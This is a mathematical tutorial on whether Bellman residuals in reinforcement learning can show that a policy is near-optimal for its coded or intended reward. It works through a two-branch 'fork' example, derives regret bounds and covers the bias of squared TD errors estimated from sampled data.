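# Can Bellman residuals verify that a learned policy achieves its intended reward?

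## Value functions, Bellman residuals and the claims a check could support

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from rewards. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent's behaviour to maximise its total reward over time. The result is a policy, a rule that assigns actions to states. Anyone who trains a policy will want to know whether it achieves what the reward was meant to capture.

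One candidate test uses an equation that Richard Bellman formulated in the 1950s. The equation relates the value of a state, meaning the total reward an agent can expect from there on, to the value of the state that follows. The Bellman residual is the difference between the two sides of the equation when a learned estimate supplies the values. Only the true values satisfy the equation in every state, so if the residual is zero everywhere, the estimate is correct. Comparing the estimate with the true values directly would be better, but Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) point out in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* that this is often impossible, since nobody can obtain the true values without the full model of the environment. Computing the residual requires only the estimate, the reward and knowledge of what happens in a single step.

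However, there is more than one Bellman equation, and each has its own residual. One of these residuals can be zero even when the policy is bad.

### The decision process and the fork example

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning*, define by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P, a reward function r, a discount factor γ and a rule for the starting state. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s, and r(s, a) is the reward for doing so, a number between 0 and 1. The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and action. *Is the Bellman residual a bad proxy?* (Geist, Piot and Pietquin, 2016) notes that residual methods rely on this assumption through the Bellman equation, whereas methods that search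 directly for a policy with a high return do not necessarily need it. The sets of states and actions are assumed to be finite below.

The discount factor is at least 0 and less than 1, and it sets how much later rewards count. A run with rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on has the discounted return

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A reward of c at every step, for ever, has a discounted return of c/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, this return is 100c, and a reward a hundred steps away is worth about 37 per cent of an immediate one.

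The fork is a small example with γ = 0.99. In state s the agent can take action L or R, and neither gives an immediate reward. L leads to state s_L, which gives a reward of 0.40 at every step forever, and R leads to state s_R, which gives 0.59 at every step forever. The only action in s_L and s_R is to stay. The value of s_L is therefore 0.40/0.01 = 40, and the value of s_R is 59. The agent reaches these states one step after s, so the value of taking L in s is 0.99 × 40 = 39.6 and the value of taking R is 0.99 × 59 = 58.41.

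| State | Action | Reward | Next state | True value of taking the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | L | 0 | s_L | 39.6 |
| s | R | 0 | s_R | 58.41 |
| s_L | stay | 0.40 | s_L | 40 |
| s_R | stay | 0.59 | s_R | 59 |

An agent that chooses L gives up 58.41 − 39.6 = 18.81.

### Policies, values and critics

A policy π gives, for each state, the action to take or a probability for each action. Its state value V^π(s) is the expected discounted return of an agent that starts in s and follows π. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the expected discounted return of an agent that takes a in s and follows π afterwards. The policy π_L chooses L at the fork, and π_R chooses R. V^{π_L}(s) is 39.6, while Q^{π_L}(s, R) is 58.41. Although π_L never takes R, Q^{π_L}(s, R) is well defined because it is the value of taking R once and then following π_L.

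The optimal values V*(s) and Q*(s, a) are the highest that any policy can reach from state s, or from s after action a. One policy can reach all of these maxima. HTW Dresden's *Bellman Equations and Optimal Policies* shows that when each of two policies is better than the other from some state, a third policy has a higher return than both. Agarwal and colleagues prove the stronger result that a single fixed, deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal from every state.

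The greedy policy for a table of action values Q takes the action with the largest value in each state. The greedy policy for Q* is optimal. Szepesvári observes in the lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem* that ties are common, because duplicating an action creates one. An optimal policy may break ties in any way, so a policy can disagree with a reference policy in half of all states and still be optimal. A check should therefore compare values rather than actions.

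In practice the true values are unknown, and training produces an estimate of them, called the critic. In some algorithms the policy is the greedy policy for the critic, while in others the two are separate. *On the Optimality and Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, 2022) studies an actor-critic method of the second kind. Each round updates the critic by applying the Bellman operator for the current policy once, and moves the policy (the actor) in a direction computed from the critic. Such a policy may not always take the action with the highest estimated value, which is a source of many misunderstandings about residuals.

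The value error is the distance between the critic and the true value function it estimates. The regret is the return of the best policy minus the return of the policy under test, or V*(s) − V^π(s) for a run that starts in s. At the fork, π_L has a regret of 18.81, which does not depend on any critic.

The occupancy of a policy is the discounted share of time it spends in each state-action pair. The policy's return is the average reward under its occupancy, times 1/(1 − γ). Starting from s, π_R spends a share of 0.01 on its first action and 0.99 in s_R, so its return is 100 × 0.99 × 0.59 = 58.41, as in the table.

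### Two operators, each with a single fixed point

A Bellman operator turns one table of action values into another by looking one step ahead. The operator for a given policy π is

T^π Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)],

where the expectation runs over the next state s′, drawn from P, and the next action a′, drawn from π. The optimality operator replaces the policy's next action with the best one according to Q:

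T Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)].

Applying a Bellman operator to a table Q gives the Bellman backup of Q. Separating the first reward from the rest of the return shows that Q^π is a fixed point of its own operator, so Q^π = T^π Q^π. No other table satisfies this equation, because Bellman operators bring any two different tables closer together. A table that passes the test must therefore be Q^π.

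Measure the distance between two tables by the maximum norm, ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖, which is the largest absolute difference between them in any entry. The claim is that

‖T Q₁ − T Q₂‖ ≤ γ ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖,

so that T is a γ-contraction. The proof needs one small fact: the maxima of two finite lists f and g differ by no more than the largest difference between corresponding entries. To see this, suppose that f has the larger maximum, at position x. Then max f − max g is at most f(x) − g(x), because max g is at least g(x). Now subtract the two backups. The reward is the same in both, so it cancels, and

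|T Q₁(s, a) − T Q₂(s, a)| = γ |E[max Q₁(s′, ·) − max Q₂(s′, ·)]| ≤ γ ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖,

since each difference of maxima is at most ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖ and an average of such differences cannot exceed it. For T^π the argument is shorter, with an average over next actions where T has a maximum.

T has at most one fixed point. If Q₁ and Q₂ are both fixed points, then ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖ = ‖T Q₁ − T Q₂‖ ≤ γ ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖. Since γ is below 1, the distance must be zero, so Q₁ = Q₂.

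Applying T repeatedly to any table Q₀ shows that a fixed point exists. The first application moves the table by some distance d, the second by at most γd, the third by at most γ²d, and so on. These distances have a finite sum, so the tables converge to a limit, which is a fixed point because a contraction keeps nearby tables close together. This is the contraction mapping theorem, which Huang (2019) states for contractions on closed subsets of any Banach space (a complete space with a norm). Tables with finitely many entries form such a space. Convergence can be slow. At the fork, starting from a table of zeros, the error in the value of s_R is initially 59 and is still about 21.6 after a hundred applications.

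It remains to show that the greedy policy for the fixed point of T is optimal. Suppose that Q = T Q, and let π be the greedy policy for Q. Since π always chooses the maximising action, T Q = T^π Q. Hence Q = T^π Q, and by uniqueness Q = Q^π. For any other policy π′, the average over next actions cannot exceed the maximum, so T^{π′} Q ≤ T Q = Q in every entry. Larger inputs to T^{π′} give larger outputs, so applying it repeatedly preserves the inequality, and the results converge to Q^{π′}. Therefore Q^{π′} ≤ Q = Q^π, which means that Q is Q* and π is optimal. This argument covers policies that depend only on the current state. Szepesvári's notes extend the result to policies with memory by showing that, for any such policy and starting state, there is a memoryless policy with the same occupancy and therefore the same return.

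All of this requires γ < 1. The HTW Dresden page warns that uniqueness can fail at γ = 1. For example, if a state gives no reward and always leads back to itself, its Bellman equation is v = v, which every number satisfies. Tasks with a fixed number of steps avoid this problem without discounting. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, works in this setting and uses a separate value function for each step. The value after the last step is set to zero, so the equation for the last step determines the values there, these determine the values one step earlier, and so on back to the start.

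### Evaluation, optimality and policy residuals

The **evaluation residual** of a critic Q for a policy π is Q − T^π Q. If it is zero at every state-action pair, Q is a fixed point of T^π and so equals Q^π. Fujimoto and colleagues state that the residual is zero everywhere if and only if the value error is zero everywhere. Computing the residual requires the exact expectation over next states. A difference computed from one sampled transition is a temporal-difference (TD) error, which includes sampling noise unless the environment and the policy are both deterministic.

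A zero evaluation residual shows that the critic is accurate, not that the policy is good. For example, suppose we test the table of true values for the fork against π_L. At (s, L), the critic's value is 39.6 and the backup is 0 + 0.99 × 40 = 39.6. The other three entries also match. The critic gives exactly what π_L earns, yet π_L still loses 18.81. People who report that "the Bellman error went to zero" often want to conclude something about the policy, but a critic can be accurate about a poor policy.

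The **optimality residual** is Q − T Q. If it is zero everywhere, then Q = Q*, and the greedy policy for Q is optimal. This is the stronger test for the greedy policy. However, the residual depends only on the critic, not on the acting policy π, so it supports a conclusion about π only if π takes actions that the critic ranks highest.

In the fork, the agent never returns to s after leaving it and has no further choices to make. The value of each action in s therefore doesn't depend on which action the policy would choose there, so Q^{π_L}, Q^{π_R} and Q* are identical. This means the critic in the last example has zero evaluation residual for π_L and zero optimality residual, so it passes both tests even though the actor takes the wrong action.

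The two residuals differ once another state leads into s. If we add a state s₀ before the fork, with no reward and a single action that leads to s, that action is worth 0.99 × 39.6 = 39.204 under π_L and 0.99 × 58.41 = 57.826 under the best policy. An exact critic for π_L then has an optimality residual of about −18.62 at s₀, which reveals the bad choice at s. A critic equal to Q* would overstate the return of π_L from s₀ by the same amount.

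The **policy residual** is defined using state values. For a function V of states, the optimality operator is T V(s) = max over a of {r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]}, and it is a γ-contraction by the same proof. The policy residual is T V^π − V^π, written T v_π − v_π by Geist and colleagues, who minimise it over policies. At each state, it is the most an agent could gain by changing its action there once and following π afterwards. In terms of action values, it is [max over a of Q^π(s, a)] − V^π(s).

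Unlike the other two, the policy residual is never negative, because one option is always to do what π would have done. If it is zero everywhere, V^π satisfies the optimality equation, whose solution is unique, so V^π = V* and π is optimal. This means that if no single change of action at any state can improve a policy, no combination of changes can either. For π_L, the policy residual at s is 58.41 − 39.6 = 18.81, which shows that π_L is not optimal.

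The residual must use state values, because the analogous difference for action values, T Q^{π_L} − Q^{π_L}, is zero everywhere at the fork. Its maximum covers only *next* actions, and s is never a next state. V^π must also be the policy's true value. Geist and colleagues note that the residual is no longer guaranteed to be non-negative when an arbitrary function, such as an inaccurate critic, replaces V^π.

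The policy residual tests what we care about, but this second requirement makes it awkward to use because we usually don't know the values it needs. For a small, fully known MDP, we can solve for them, because V = T^π V is a linear system with one equation per state. Otherwise, a natural approach is to combine two checks. If a critic's evaluation residual is zero everywhere, the critic equals Q^π, and we can compute the policy residual by comparing the critic's largest entry in each state with the average of its entries under π. At the fork, these are 58.41 and 39.6.

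### What "verified" could mean

Someone who says that a small Bellman residual verifies a policy could be making any of three claims:

- The critic claim: the critic is accurate for this policy.
- The coded-reward claim: the policy is near-optimal for the coded reward, the signal r that appears in the Bellman equation and in training.
- The intended-reward claim: the policy is near-optimal for the intended reward, the objective that the designers wanted the policy to achieve.

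Here, a policy is "near-optimal" if it is ε-optimal as defined in Szepesvári's notes, meaning that its value falls short of V* by at most ε in every state, so ε = 0 gives optimality. A residual of exactly zero is an idealisation, and relating a small nonzero residual to ε requires a bound.

A zero evaluation residual establishes only the critic claim. An operator who wants to forecast what a deployed policy will earn needs that claim, but it can hold while the coded-reward claim fails, as happens with π_L.

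The coded-reward claim can also hold while the critic claim fails. Suppose the critic at the fork gives L the value 0 and R the value 1. The true values are 39.6 and 58.41, so the value error at (s, R) is more than 57. The greedy policy still chooses R and has no regret, because good decisions require only that the critic rank the best action first. Rejecting policies because their critics have large residuals will therefore sometimes mean rejecting an optimal one.

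Either of two results would support the coded-reward claim. The first is a zero policy residual, computed either directly or through an exact critic. The second is a zero optimality residual, together with a check that the acting policy takes only actions that the critic ranks highest. This check takes little computation because it involves no expectation over next states, but a separately trained actor may not pass it.

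No residual can establish the intended-reward claim without a further premise. The operators T^π and T take the reward r as given, and every proof above holds for any r. Agarwal and colleagues describe a travel assistant whose reward is 1 if it books the trip, and mention that the reward could also reflect the quality or price of the travel package. These reward functions have different operators and, in general, different fixed points. If the designers cared about price but coded only the booking, a policy with a policy residual of zero in every state is optimal for the booking reward. Concluding that it also finds good prices requires a separate argument connecting the coded reward to the intended one.

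## Bounding the lost return when every state can be checked

The contraction property still bounds the lost return when a critic's residual is small but not zero. Suppose we know the transition probabilities and the rewards, so a program can compute the exact residual at every state. We write ε for the largest absolute residual.

### From the residual to the value error

Let Q be a critic for the policy π, with evaluation residuals no larger than ε. The distance from Q to the true values Q^π is at most the distance from Q to its own backup plus the distance from that backup to Q^π:

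‖Q − Q^π‖ ≤ ‖Q − T^π Q‖ + ‖T^π Q − T^π Q^π‖ ≤ ε + γ ‖Q − Q^π‖.

The first inequality uses the fact that Q^π is its own backup, and the second uses the contraction. Moving the last term to the left and dividing by 1 − γ gives

‖Q − Q^π‖ ≤ ε/(1 − γ).

The same steps bound the distance to Q* when T replaces T^π, and they also work for state values. In *Finite-Sample Analysis of Bellman Residual Minimization* (2010), Maillard, Munos and colleagues trace this maximum-norm link between residual and value error to a 1994 paper by Ronald Williams and Leemon Baird.

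Suppose a critic for the fork values s_L at 50 and s_R at 49. The backup of s_L is 0.40 + 0.99 × 50 = 49.9, and the backup of s_R is 0.59 + 0.99 × 49 = 49.1, so each residual is 0.1 in size. With γ = 0.99, the bound allows a value error of up to 10. The true values are 40 and 59, so this critic is wrong by exactly 10 in both states. The error is 100 times the residual because each state leads back to itself, so its backup carries over 99% of the critic's error.

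### From the value error to the regret

A critic V that estimates state values needs a model of the environment to rank actions, because its one-step greedy policy picks the action that maximizes r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]. A Q-function estimates the value of each action directly, so picking the greedy action doesn't require a model.

Let π be the one-step greedy policy for V. Since π always takes the maximising action, T^π V = T V, and V has the same residual in both Bellman equations. It therefore lies within ε/(1 − γ) of V* and also within ε/(1 − γ) of V^π, so the regret cannot exceed 2ε/(1 − γ). Comparing both true value functions with the backup of V rather than with V itself saves a factor of γ:

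Suppose the Bellman residual |TV − V| of a learned value function V is at most ε in every state, and the policy π is greedy with respect to V. Here T is the Bellman optimality operator, T^π is the Bellman operator for π, γ < 1 is the discount factor, and ‖·‖ is the largest absolute value over states. Since π is greedy, TV = T^π V, so the return lost by following π instead of an optimal policy satisfies V* − V^π = (T V* − T V) + (T^π V − T^π V^π) ≤ γ‖V* − V‖ + γ‖V − V^π‖ ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ) in every state. The first inequality holds because both operators shrink distances by at least a factor of γ, and the second because V is within ε/(1 − γ) of both V* and V^π.

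For a Q-function, let M be the critic's largest entry in state s. V*(s) is at most M + ε/(1 − γ), because each entry of Q* exceeds the critic's by at most ε/(1 − γ). V^π(s) is at least M − ε/(1 − γ), because π takes the action whose entry is M. The regret is therefore at most 2ε/(1 − γ). This bound no longer has a factor of γ in the numerator, because π chooses actions directly from the critic's entries, without a lookahead that would discount their errors. At γ = 0.99, losing that factor raises the bound by about one per cent.

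*Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2011) credits the bound for state values, 2γε/(1 − γ), to a 1993 report by Williams and Baird. In *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, Singh and Yee (1994) proved bounds of the same form in terms of η, the largest distance between the critic and the optimal values. These are 2γη/(1 − γ) for state values and 2η/(1 − γ) for Q-functions. The proof considers the state where the greedy policy's loss, L, is largest. According to the critic, the greedy action there is at least as good as the optimal one. Since the critic errs by at most η, the greedy action can be worse by at most 2γη. From the next step on, the policy can lose at most L, discounted once, so L ≤ 2γη + γL.

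Computing η requires knowing V*. Singh and Yee suggest replacing η with ε/(1 − γ), which turns their bound for state values into 2γε/(1 − γ)², and they refer readers to Williams and Baird for a tighter bound. For the fork critic with values of 50 and 49, the direct bound is 19.8. The substituted bound is 1,980, although no policy's return can exceed 100 when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

### How close the bound comes to the actual loss

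Setting the value of s to 49.5 completes the fork critic. This is the larger of the two lookahead values (0.99 × 50 = 49.5 for L and 0.99 × 49 = 48.51 for R), so the residual at s is zero and ε is still 0.1. The greedy policy goes left and loses 18.81 of return, below the bound of 19.8.

The remaining gap between the loss and the bound disappears if ε falls to 0.095. A critic with residuals of that size can value both branches at 49.5, so the two actions tie. If the policy breaks the tie by going left, it loses 18.81, which equals the bound, 2 × 0.99 × 0.095/0.01. No smaller bound that depends only on ε and γ could hold for every decision problem.

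*Policy Error Bounds for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Factored Linear Models* (Ávila Pires and Szepesvári, 2016) uses a fork of the same shape to prove the corresponding result for errors in a model of the environment. Because the agent's model is inaccurate at the fork state, the agent takes the branch with the higher immediate reward and the lower future return. Adjusting the rewards brings the loss arbitrarily close to 2γ/(1 − γ) times the model error.

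The bound that starts from η is also attainable, although the lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* describe it as quite likely loose. Suppose an agent can stay in its current state for a reward of 0.302, or leave for a reward of 0.5 and then earn 0.5 at every later step. Both states have an optimal value of 50. If a critic values the first state at 50.1 and the second at 49.9, staying and leaving look equally good, at 49.901. An agent that always stays earns 30.2. It loses 19.8, even though the critic is off by only 0.1, because it repeats the same small mistake at every step.

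Below the threshold, the worst-case bound can be far too pessimistic. If every residual at the fork is smaller than 0.095, the critic must value s_R above s_L, and the greedy policy loses nothing. Yet at ε = 0.09 the bound is still 17.82, because it does not account for the gap of 18.81 in value between the two actions. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) accounts for such gaps when actions are continuous. Let d be the distance from the chosen action to the nearest optimal one. If true value falls off around the best action at least as fast as g·d², and the critic's error allows a one-step loss of at most Λ·d, then d cannot exceed Λ/g and the one-step loss cannot exceed Λ²/g. Halving the critic's error then quarters the limit on the loss.

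A maximum over all states can also include states that do not matter. Suppose the agent starts in a new state before the fork, and can either stay there for a reward of 0.60 at every step or move on to s. Staying is worth 60 and moving on is worth at most 57.83, so the agent stays for ever if its critic correctly values the new state at 60, even if the critic is as bad as before at the fork. Its regret from the starting state is zero, but its largest regret over all states is still 18.81. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári use a similar construction to argue that the maximum norm can be harsh. The bound remains valid, but it covers starting points that the operator may never use.

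The table gives the largest ε that guarantees a regret of at most 1.

| Discount factor γ | Largest possible return | ε for a state-value critic | ε for a Q-function | ε for a state-value critic, after Singh and Yee's substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.0556 | 0.05 | 0.0056 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.00505 | 0.005 | 0.00005 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.0005005 | 0.0005 | 0.0000005 |

The requirement tightens tenfold from row to row partly because a regret of 1 is a smaller share of the largest possible return in a longer problem. It is 10 per cent at γ = 0.9 and 0.1 per cent at γ = 0.999. An operator who would accept losing 1 per cent of the largest possible return needs an ε of about 0.005 in all three rows. A regret of 2γε/(1 − γ) is equivalent to giving up a reward of 2γε at every step for ever.

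A policy with small regret can still fail at its task. Singh and Yee warn about this problem in tasks whose only purpose is to reach a goal. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that lies 300 steps away has a discounted value of about 0.049, so a policy that never reaches the goal has a regret of only about 0.049. The bound for state values rules out such a policy only if ε is below about 0.00025.

### Finding the largest residual

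The bound requires a maximum over all states, and the number of states usually grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them. In one test problem from *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs*, an administrator manages a network of machines, each working or broken, and can reboot one machine per step or do nothing. A network of 30 machines has about a billion states and 33 billion state-action pairs.

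Exact checking is still possible if the problem has enough structure. If the critic is a weighted sum of functions that each depend on a few machines, and the condition of each machine depends only on a few neighbours, then the residual is also a sum of terms that each involve only a few machines. An algorithm can then find the largest residual by eliminating one machine at a time. It collects the terms that involve that machine and replaces them with a table of their maximum for each setting of the neighbouring machines. The number left after the last elimination is the largest residual. The running time grows exponentially with the number of machines covered by the largest intermediate table, not with the total number of machines. The greedy policy must also have a compact form, as an ordered list of rules, and the algorithm repeats the maximisation for each rule over the states where that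 rule applies. A neural-network critic generally does not split into such terms.

### Signed residuals and the errors they hide

The bound ε/(1 − γ) treats every residual as if it had the maximum size and the same sign. Fujimoto and colleagues prove an exact relation that keeps the signs. Write e(s, a) for the residual Q − T^π Q and Δ(s, a) for the signed value error Q − Q^π. Subtracting the equation Q^π = T^π Q^π from the definition of the residual cancels the rewards and leaves

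e(s, a) = Δ(s, a) − γE[Δ(s′, a′)].

The value error at one pair is therefore the residual there plus the discounted value error at the next pair. Using the same equation for the next pair, then for the one after, and so on, gives

Δ(s, a) = E[e₀ + γe₁ + γ²e₂ + …],

where eₜ is the residual at the pair that the policy reaches after t steps. The leftover term after n substitutions carries a factor of γⁿ and vanishes. In terms of occupancy, the value error is 1/(1 − γ) times the average signed residual along the policy's path from (s, a). *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) contains an earlier version for tasks with a fixed number of steps.

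The equation for e shows how a large value error can produce a small residual. If the critic is too high by the same amount at two successive pairs, the errors almost cancel in the subtraction. At γ = 0.99, a critic that exceeds the true values by 100 everywhere has a residual of 100 − 99 = 1. Fujimoto and colleagues compare such a critic with one whose errors are +1 or −1 at random. When the errors at successive pairs are independent, the second critic's average absolute residual is also 1, so this average cannot be used to tell a value error of 100 from a value error of 1.

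Errors that alternate in sign instead make the residual larger than the value error. If the error is +x at one pair and −x at the next, the residual is x + γx. At γ = 0.99, a residual of 1 then corresponds to an error of 1/1.99, or about 0.5, so when the largest residual is 1, the largest value error could be anywhere between about 0.5 and 100.

Fujimoto and colleagues give the same range for averages, so an average absolute residual of 1 would allow an average value error from about 0.5 to 100. The upper limit requires that one more step of the policy leave the averaging distribution unchanged, which is not usually true of the occupancy from a fixed starting state. Suppose a policy passes through a long chain of states, and the residual is zero everywhere except at the 200th state. That residual causes a value error in each of the first 200 states, and under the policy's occupancy the average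 value error is 200 times the average residual. The limit of 100 does always hold for the error at the starting pair, by the identity above.

Adding 100 to every entry of Q* leaves the actions correctly ranked, as they were for the critic that gave L the value 0 and R the value 1. The greedy policy therefore has no regret, although the bound allows a regret of 200, twice the largest possible return.

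A slightly sharper bound removes the constant offset. Let u be the largest signed residual V − T V over all states and l the smallest, and let π be the one-step greedy policy for V. Then T V ≤ V − l everywhere. Adding a constant c to V raises T V by γc, so a second application of T gives T(T V) ≤ T V − γl, a third subtracts a further γ²l, and in the limit V* ≤ T V − γl/(1 − γ). The same argument for T^π, in the other direction, gives V^π ≥ T V − γu/(1 − γ). Subtracting these two inequalities,

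V* − V^π ≤ γ(u − l)/(1 − γ).

If the residual is the same everywhere, u equals l and the bound is zero, which is correct for the critic with the constant offset. If the residuals run from −ε to ε, as they do for the fork critic, the bound is the earlier 2γε/(1 − γ). The fork critic's residuals are +0.1 at s_L and −0.1 at s_R, so it overrates one branch and underrates the other, which misleads the greedy policy.

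The loss of 18.81 at the fork is the sum of two parts. The critic's value for s, 49.5, is 8.91 below the optimal 58.41 and 9.9 above the 39.6 that the greedy policy earns. The 9.9 is the discounted sum of residuals along the path the policy takes, which are zero at s and then 0.1 at every step in s_L. The 8.91 shortfall comes from the branch the policy does not take. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* uses this split to show that if the critic is optimistic at the starting state, meaning that its value there is at least the optimal one, the shortfall is zero or negative, and the residuals along the policy's own path are enough to bound the regret.

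### When the actor is not greedy in its critic

All the regret bounds so far concern the greedy policy, whereas many algorithms deploy a separately trained actor. Let κ be the most by which the actor falls short of its critic's maximum at any state:

max over a of Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] ≤ κ, with a′ drawn from the actor π.

Suppose that the critic's optimality residual is at most ε. As before, V*(s) is at most ε/(1 − γ) above the critic's largest entry in s. The actor's value needs more care. Its backup T^π Q can fall below T Q by up to γκ, because the actor may give up κ at the next state, so the critic's evaluation residual for this actor is at most ε + γκ. The true value of an action under the actor is then at least Q minus (ε + γκ)/(1 − γ). The actor may also give up κ at s itself. Since κ + γκ/(1 − γ) is κ/(1 − γ), the total is

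regret ≤ (2ε + κ)/(1 − γ).

The formula is the same if ε is the critic's evaluation residual for the actor, which is often what an actor-critic method tries to reduce. The extra γκ then enters the comparison with V* instead.

The bound counts a loss of κ at every step, which is accurate for an actor that repeats its mistake. For example, in a single state with two actions that both stay there and give rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, an exact critic rates the actions 60 and 59.9. An actor that always takes the worse one has κ = 0.1 and a regret of 10, which equals the bound. π_L errs only once, at the fork, but the bound still counts that error at every step. With an exact critic, its κ is 18.81 and the bound is 1,881, which is too large to be informative.

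With an exact critic, κ is the largest policy residual, and the bound reduces to that residual divided by 1 − γ. Geist and colleagues prove a version that averages the policy residual instead of taking its maximum. When the average is weighted by the optimal policy's occupancy, their bound for the fork is exact. That occupancy is 0.01 in s, where the policy residual is 18.81, so the bound is 100 × 0.01 × 18.81 = 18.81. However, these weights depend on the optimal policy, which training was supposed to find.

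A planner that looks ahead with a wrong model can have the same problem as a separate actor. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári construct a fork at which the agent's model ignores the future. The agent takes the branch with the higher immediate reward, and the value it predicts there happens to equal the optimal value. Its values are therefore correct in every state and have zero residual in the true model, yet its loss can be arbitrarily large. The one-step greedy bound does not apply because it assumes a lookahead with the true model. In terms of κ, the agent falls short of an exact critic by the full amount of its loss. Singh and Yee cover the milder case where the lookahead uses estimated rewards that are off by at most α, which adds 2α/(1 − γ) to their bound.

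### What goes wrong without discounting

Every bound above divides by 1 − γ, so none survives at γ = 1. A problem with one decision shows what can happen. In a single state, the agent can "wait", which gives no reward and leaves it where it is, or "finish", which gives 0.5 and ends the run. The best return is 0.5. The optimality equation is

V = max(V, 0.5),

and every number from 0.5 upwards satisfies it.

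If V = 0.7, the optimality residual is zero. Waiting has an estimated value of 0.7 and finishing 0.5, so the greedy policy waits at every step and earns nothing. It still passes all three checks, since 0.7 also satisfies the policy's evaluation equation, V = V, and κ is zero because the policy is greedy.

Even with the correct value, V = 0.5, a policy can choose only top-ranked actions and never collect the reward. The two actions tie at this value because waiting once loses no reward if the agent finishes later, so the policy can keep waiting for ever. This failure would show up as a policy residual of 0.5, since the true value of waiting for ever is 0 and one change of action would gain 0.5. But calculating that residual requires the policy's true value, which the equation V = V does not determine, so someone would have to add up the rewards directly.

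Discounting restores the guarantee, but the residual can still be small when the policy is poor. With V = 0.7, the residual is 0.7 × (1 − γ), which is 0.007 at γ = 0.99 and 0.0007 at γ = 0.999. The residual falls tenfold, but the greedy policy still waits forever and loses 0.5 in both cases. The bound stays correct, at about 1.4 for both values of γ, because its denominator shrinks along with the residual.

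Some undiscounted problems allow a similar bound. If a policy is certain to terminate, the sum of signed residuals along its path has a finite expected number of terms, and that number replaces 1/(1 − γ). Suppose the optimal policy terminates after N* steps on average and the greedy policy after N, where both averages depend only on the starting state. The regret from that state is then at most (N* + N)ε. For the policy that waits forever, N is infinite, and so is the bound. Without a limit on N, a sound check has to bound the true value from above and below rather than rely on a small residual.

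## Estimating the residual from sampled transitions

The bounds so far need the exact residual, which requires the transition probabilities. Most people who train a policy have only a log of transitions, each made up of a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. For a Q-function, a transition gives one TD error,

δ = Q(s, a) − r − γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′).

The mean of δ over the possible rewards and next states is the optimality residual e(s, a). The same approach works for the evaluation residual, since a program with access to the policy can average exactly over the policy's next actions. A state-value critic is harder to test because its backup compares the average outcomes of all actions, while a transition shows only one outcome of one action.

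A log does not provide a maximum over all states either, so the usual substitute is the mean squared residual, the average of e² over the state-action pairs in the data. Averaging δ² gives a biased estimate of this quantity whenever the next state is random, and collecting more data does not remove the bias.

### Why squaring the TD error adds a variance

Fix a pair (s, a). Let y = r + γ max Q(s′, ·) be the sampled target, whose mean is the backup T Q(s, a). Then δ = e + (T Q − y), and squaring gives

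δ² = e² + 2e(T Q − y) + (T Q − y)².

The middle term averages to zero, because e is a fixed number at this pair and y has mean T Q. The last term averages to the variance of y. Therefore

E[δ² | s, a] = e(s, a)² + Var(r + γ max Q(s′, ·) | s, a).

Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection*, prove that this gap remains even with infinite data.

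Noisy targets also add a variance in ordinary regression, but it is the same for every candidate and so does not affect comparisons. Here the target contains Q, so the variance differs between candidates, as *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) points out. It is small for a critic that gives all possible next states the same value and large for one that separates good next states from bad ones. The average of δ² therefore penalises critics for making the distinctions that a greedy policy needs.

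In deep Q-learning (DQN), the logged training loss compares the new network with a backup computed from an earlier copy, so it does not measure the new network's own residual. Because the earlier copy is held fixed, the target's variance does not depend on the function being trained. Zitovsky and colleagues note that minimising this fixed-target loss is sound for training.

### A correct critic with the larger TD error

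In the A-split example from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, the variance reverses a comparison. State A gives no reward and leads to B or C with equal probability. B gives a reward of 1, C gives 0, and both end the episode. There are no choices to make, and γ is 1, which causes no problems because every episode ends after two steps.

The true values of A, B and C are 1/2, 1 and 0. With these values, the TD error at A is −1/2 when the episode goes to B and +1/2 when it goes to C. With the wrong values 1/2, 3/4 and 1/4, the error at A shrinks to ±1/4, but B and C have errors of −1/4 and +1/4. Half of all transitions start in A and a quarter in each of B and C.

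| State | Share of transitions | True values: squared residual | True values: mean δ² | Wrong values: squared residual | Wrong values: mean δ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/16 |
| B | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| C | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| Weighted average | | 0 | 1/8 | 1/32 | 1/16 |

The average squared TD error is lower for the wrong values (1/16) than for the correct ones (1/8). If B has the value 1 − x and C has the value x, the average is ½(½ − x)² + ½x², which is smallest at x = 1/4, where B and C have the wrong values. A program that minimises squared TD error will settle there however many episodes it observes.

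No decision depends on these values, but the same reversal can select a bad policy. If we add a state s_X to the fork, with a single action that gives no reward and leads with equal chance to s_L or s_R, the correct critic assigns 40 to s_L, 59 to s_R and 49.005 to s_X. Its TD error at s_X is therefore ±9.405, or about 88.5 when squared. The misleading critic from the previous section, which assigns 50 to s_L and 49 to s_R, also assigns 49.005 to s_X, but its squared TD error there is only about 0.245. Its residuals in s_L and s_R are ±0.1. If 1 per cent of the transitions start in s_X and the rest in s_L and s_R, the average of δ² is 0.88 for the correct critic and 0.012 for the misleading one. Choosing the critic with the lower average therefore selects the one whose greedy policy takes the wrong branch.

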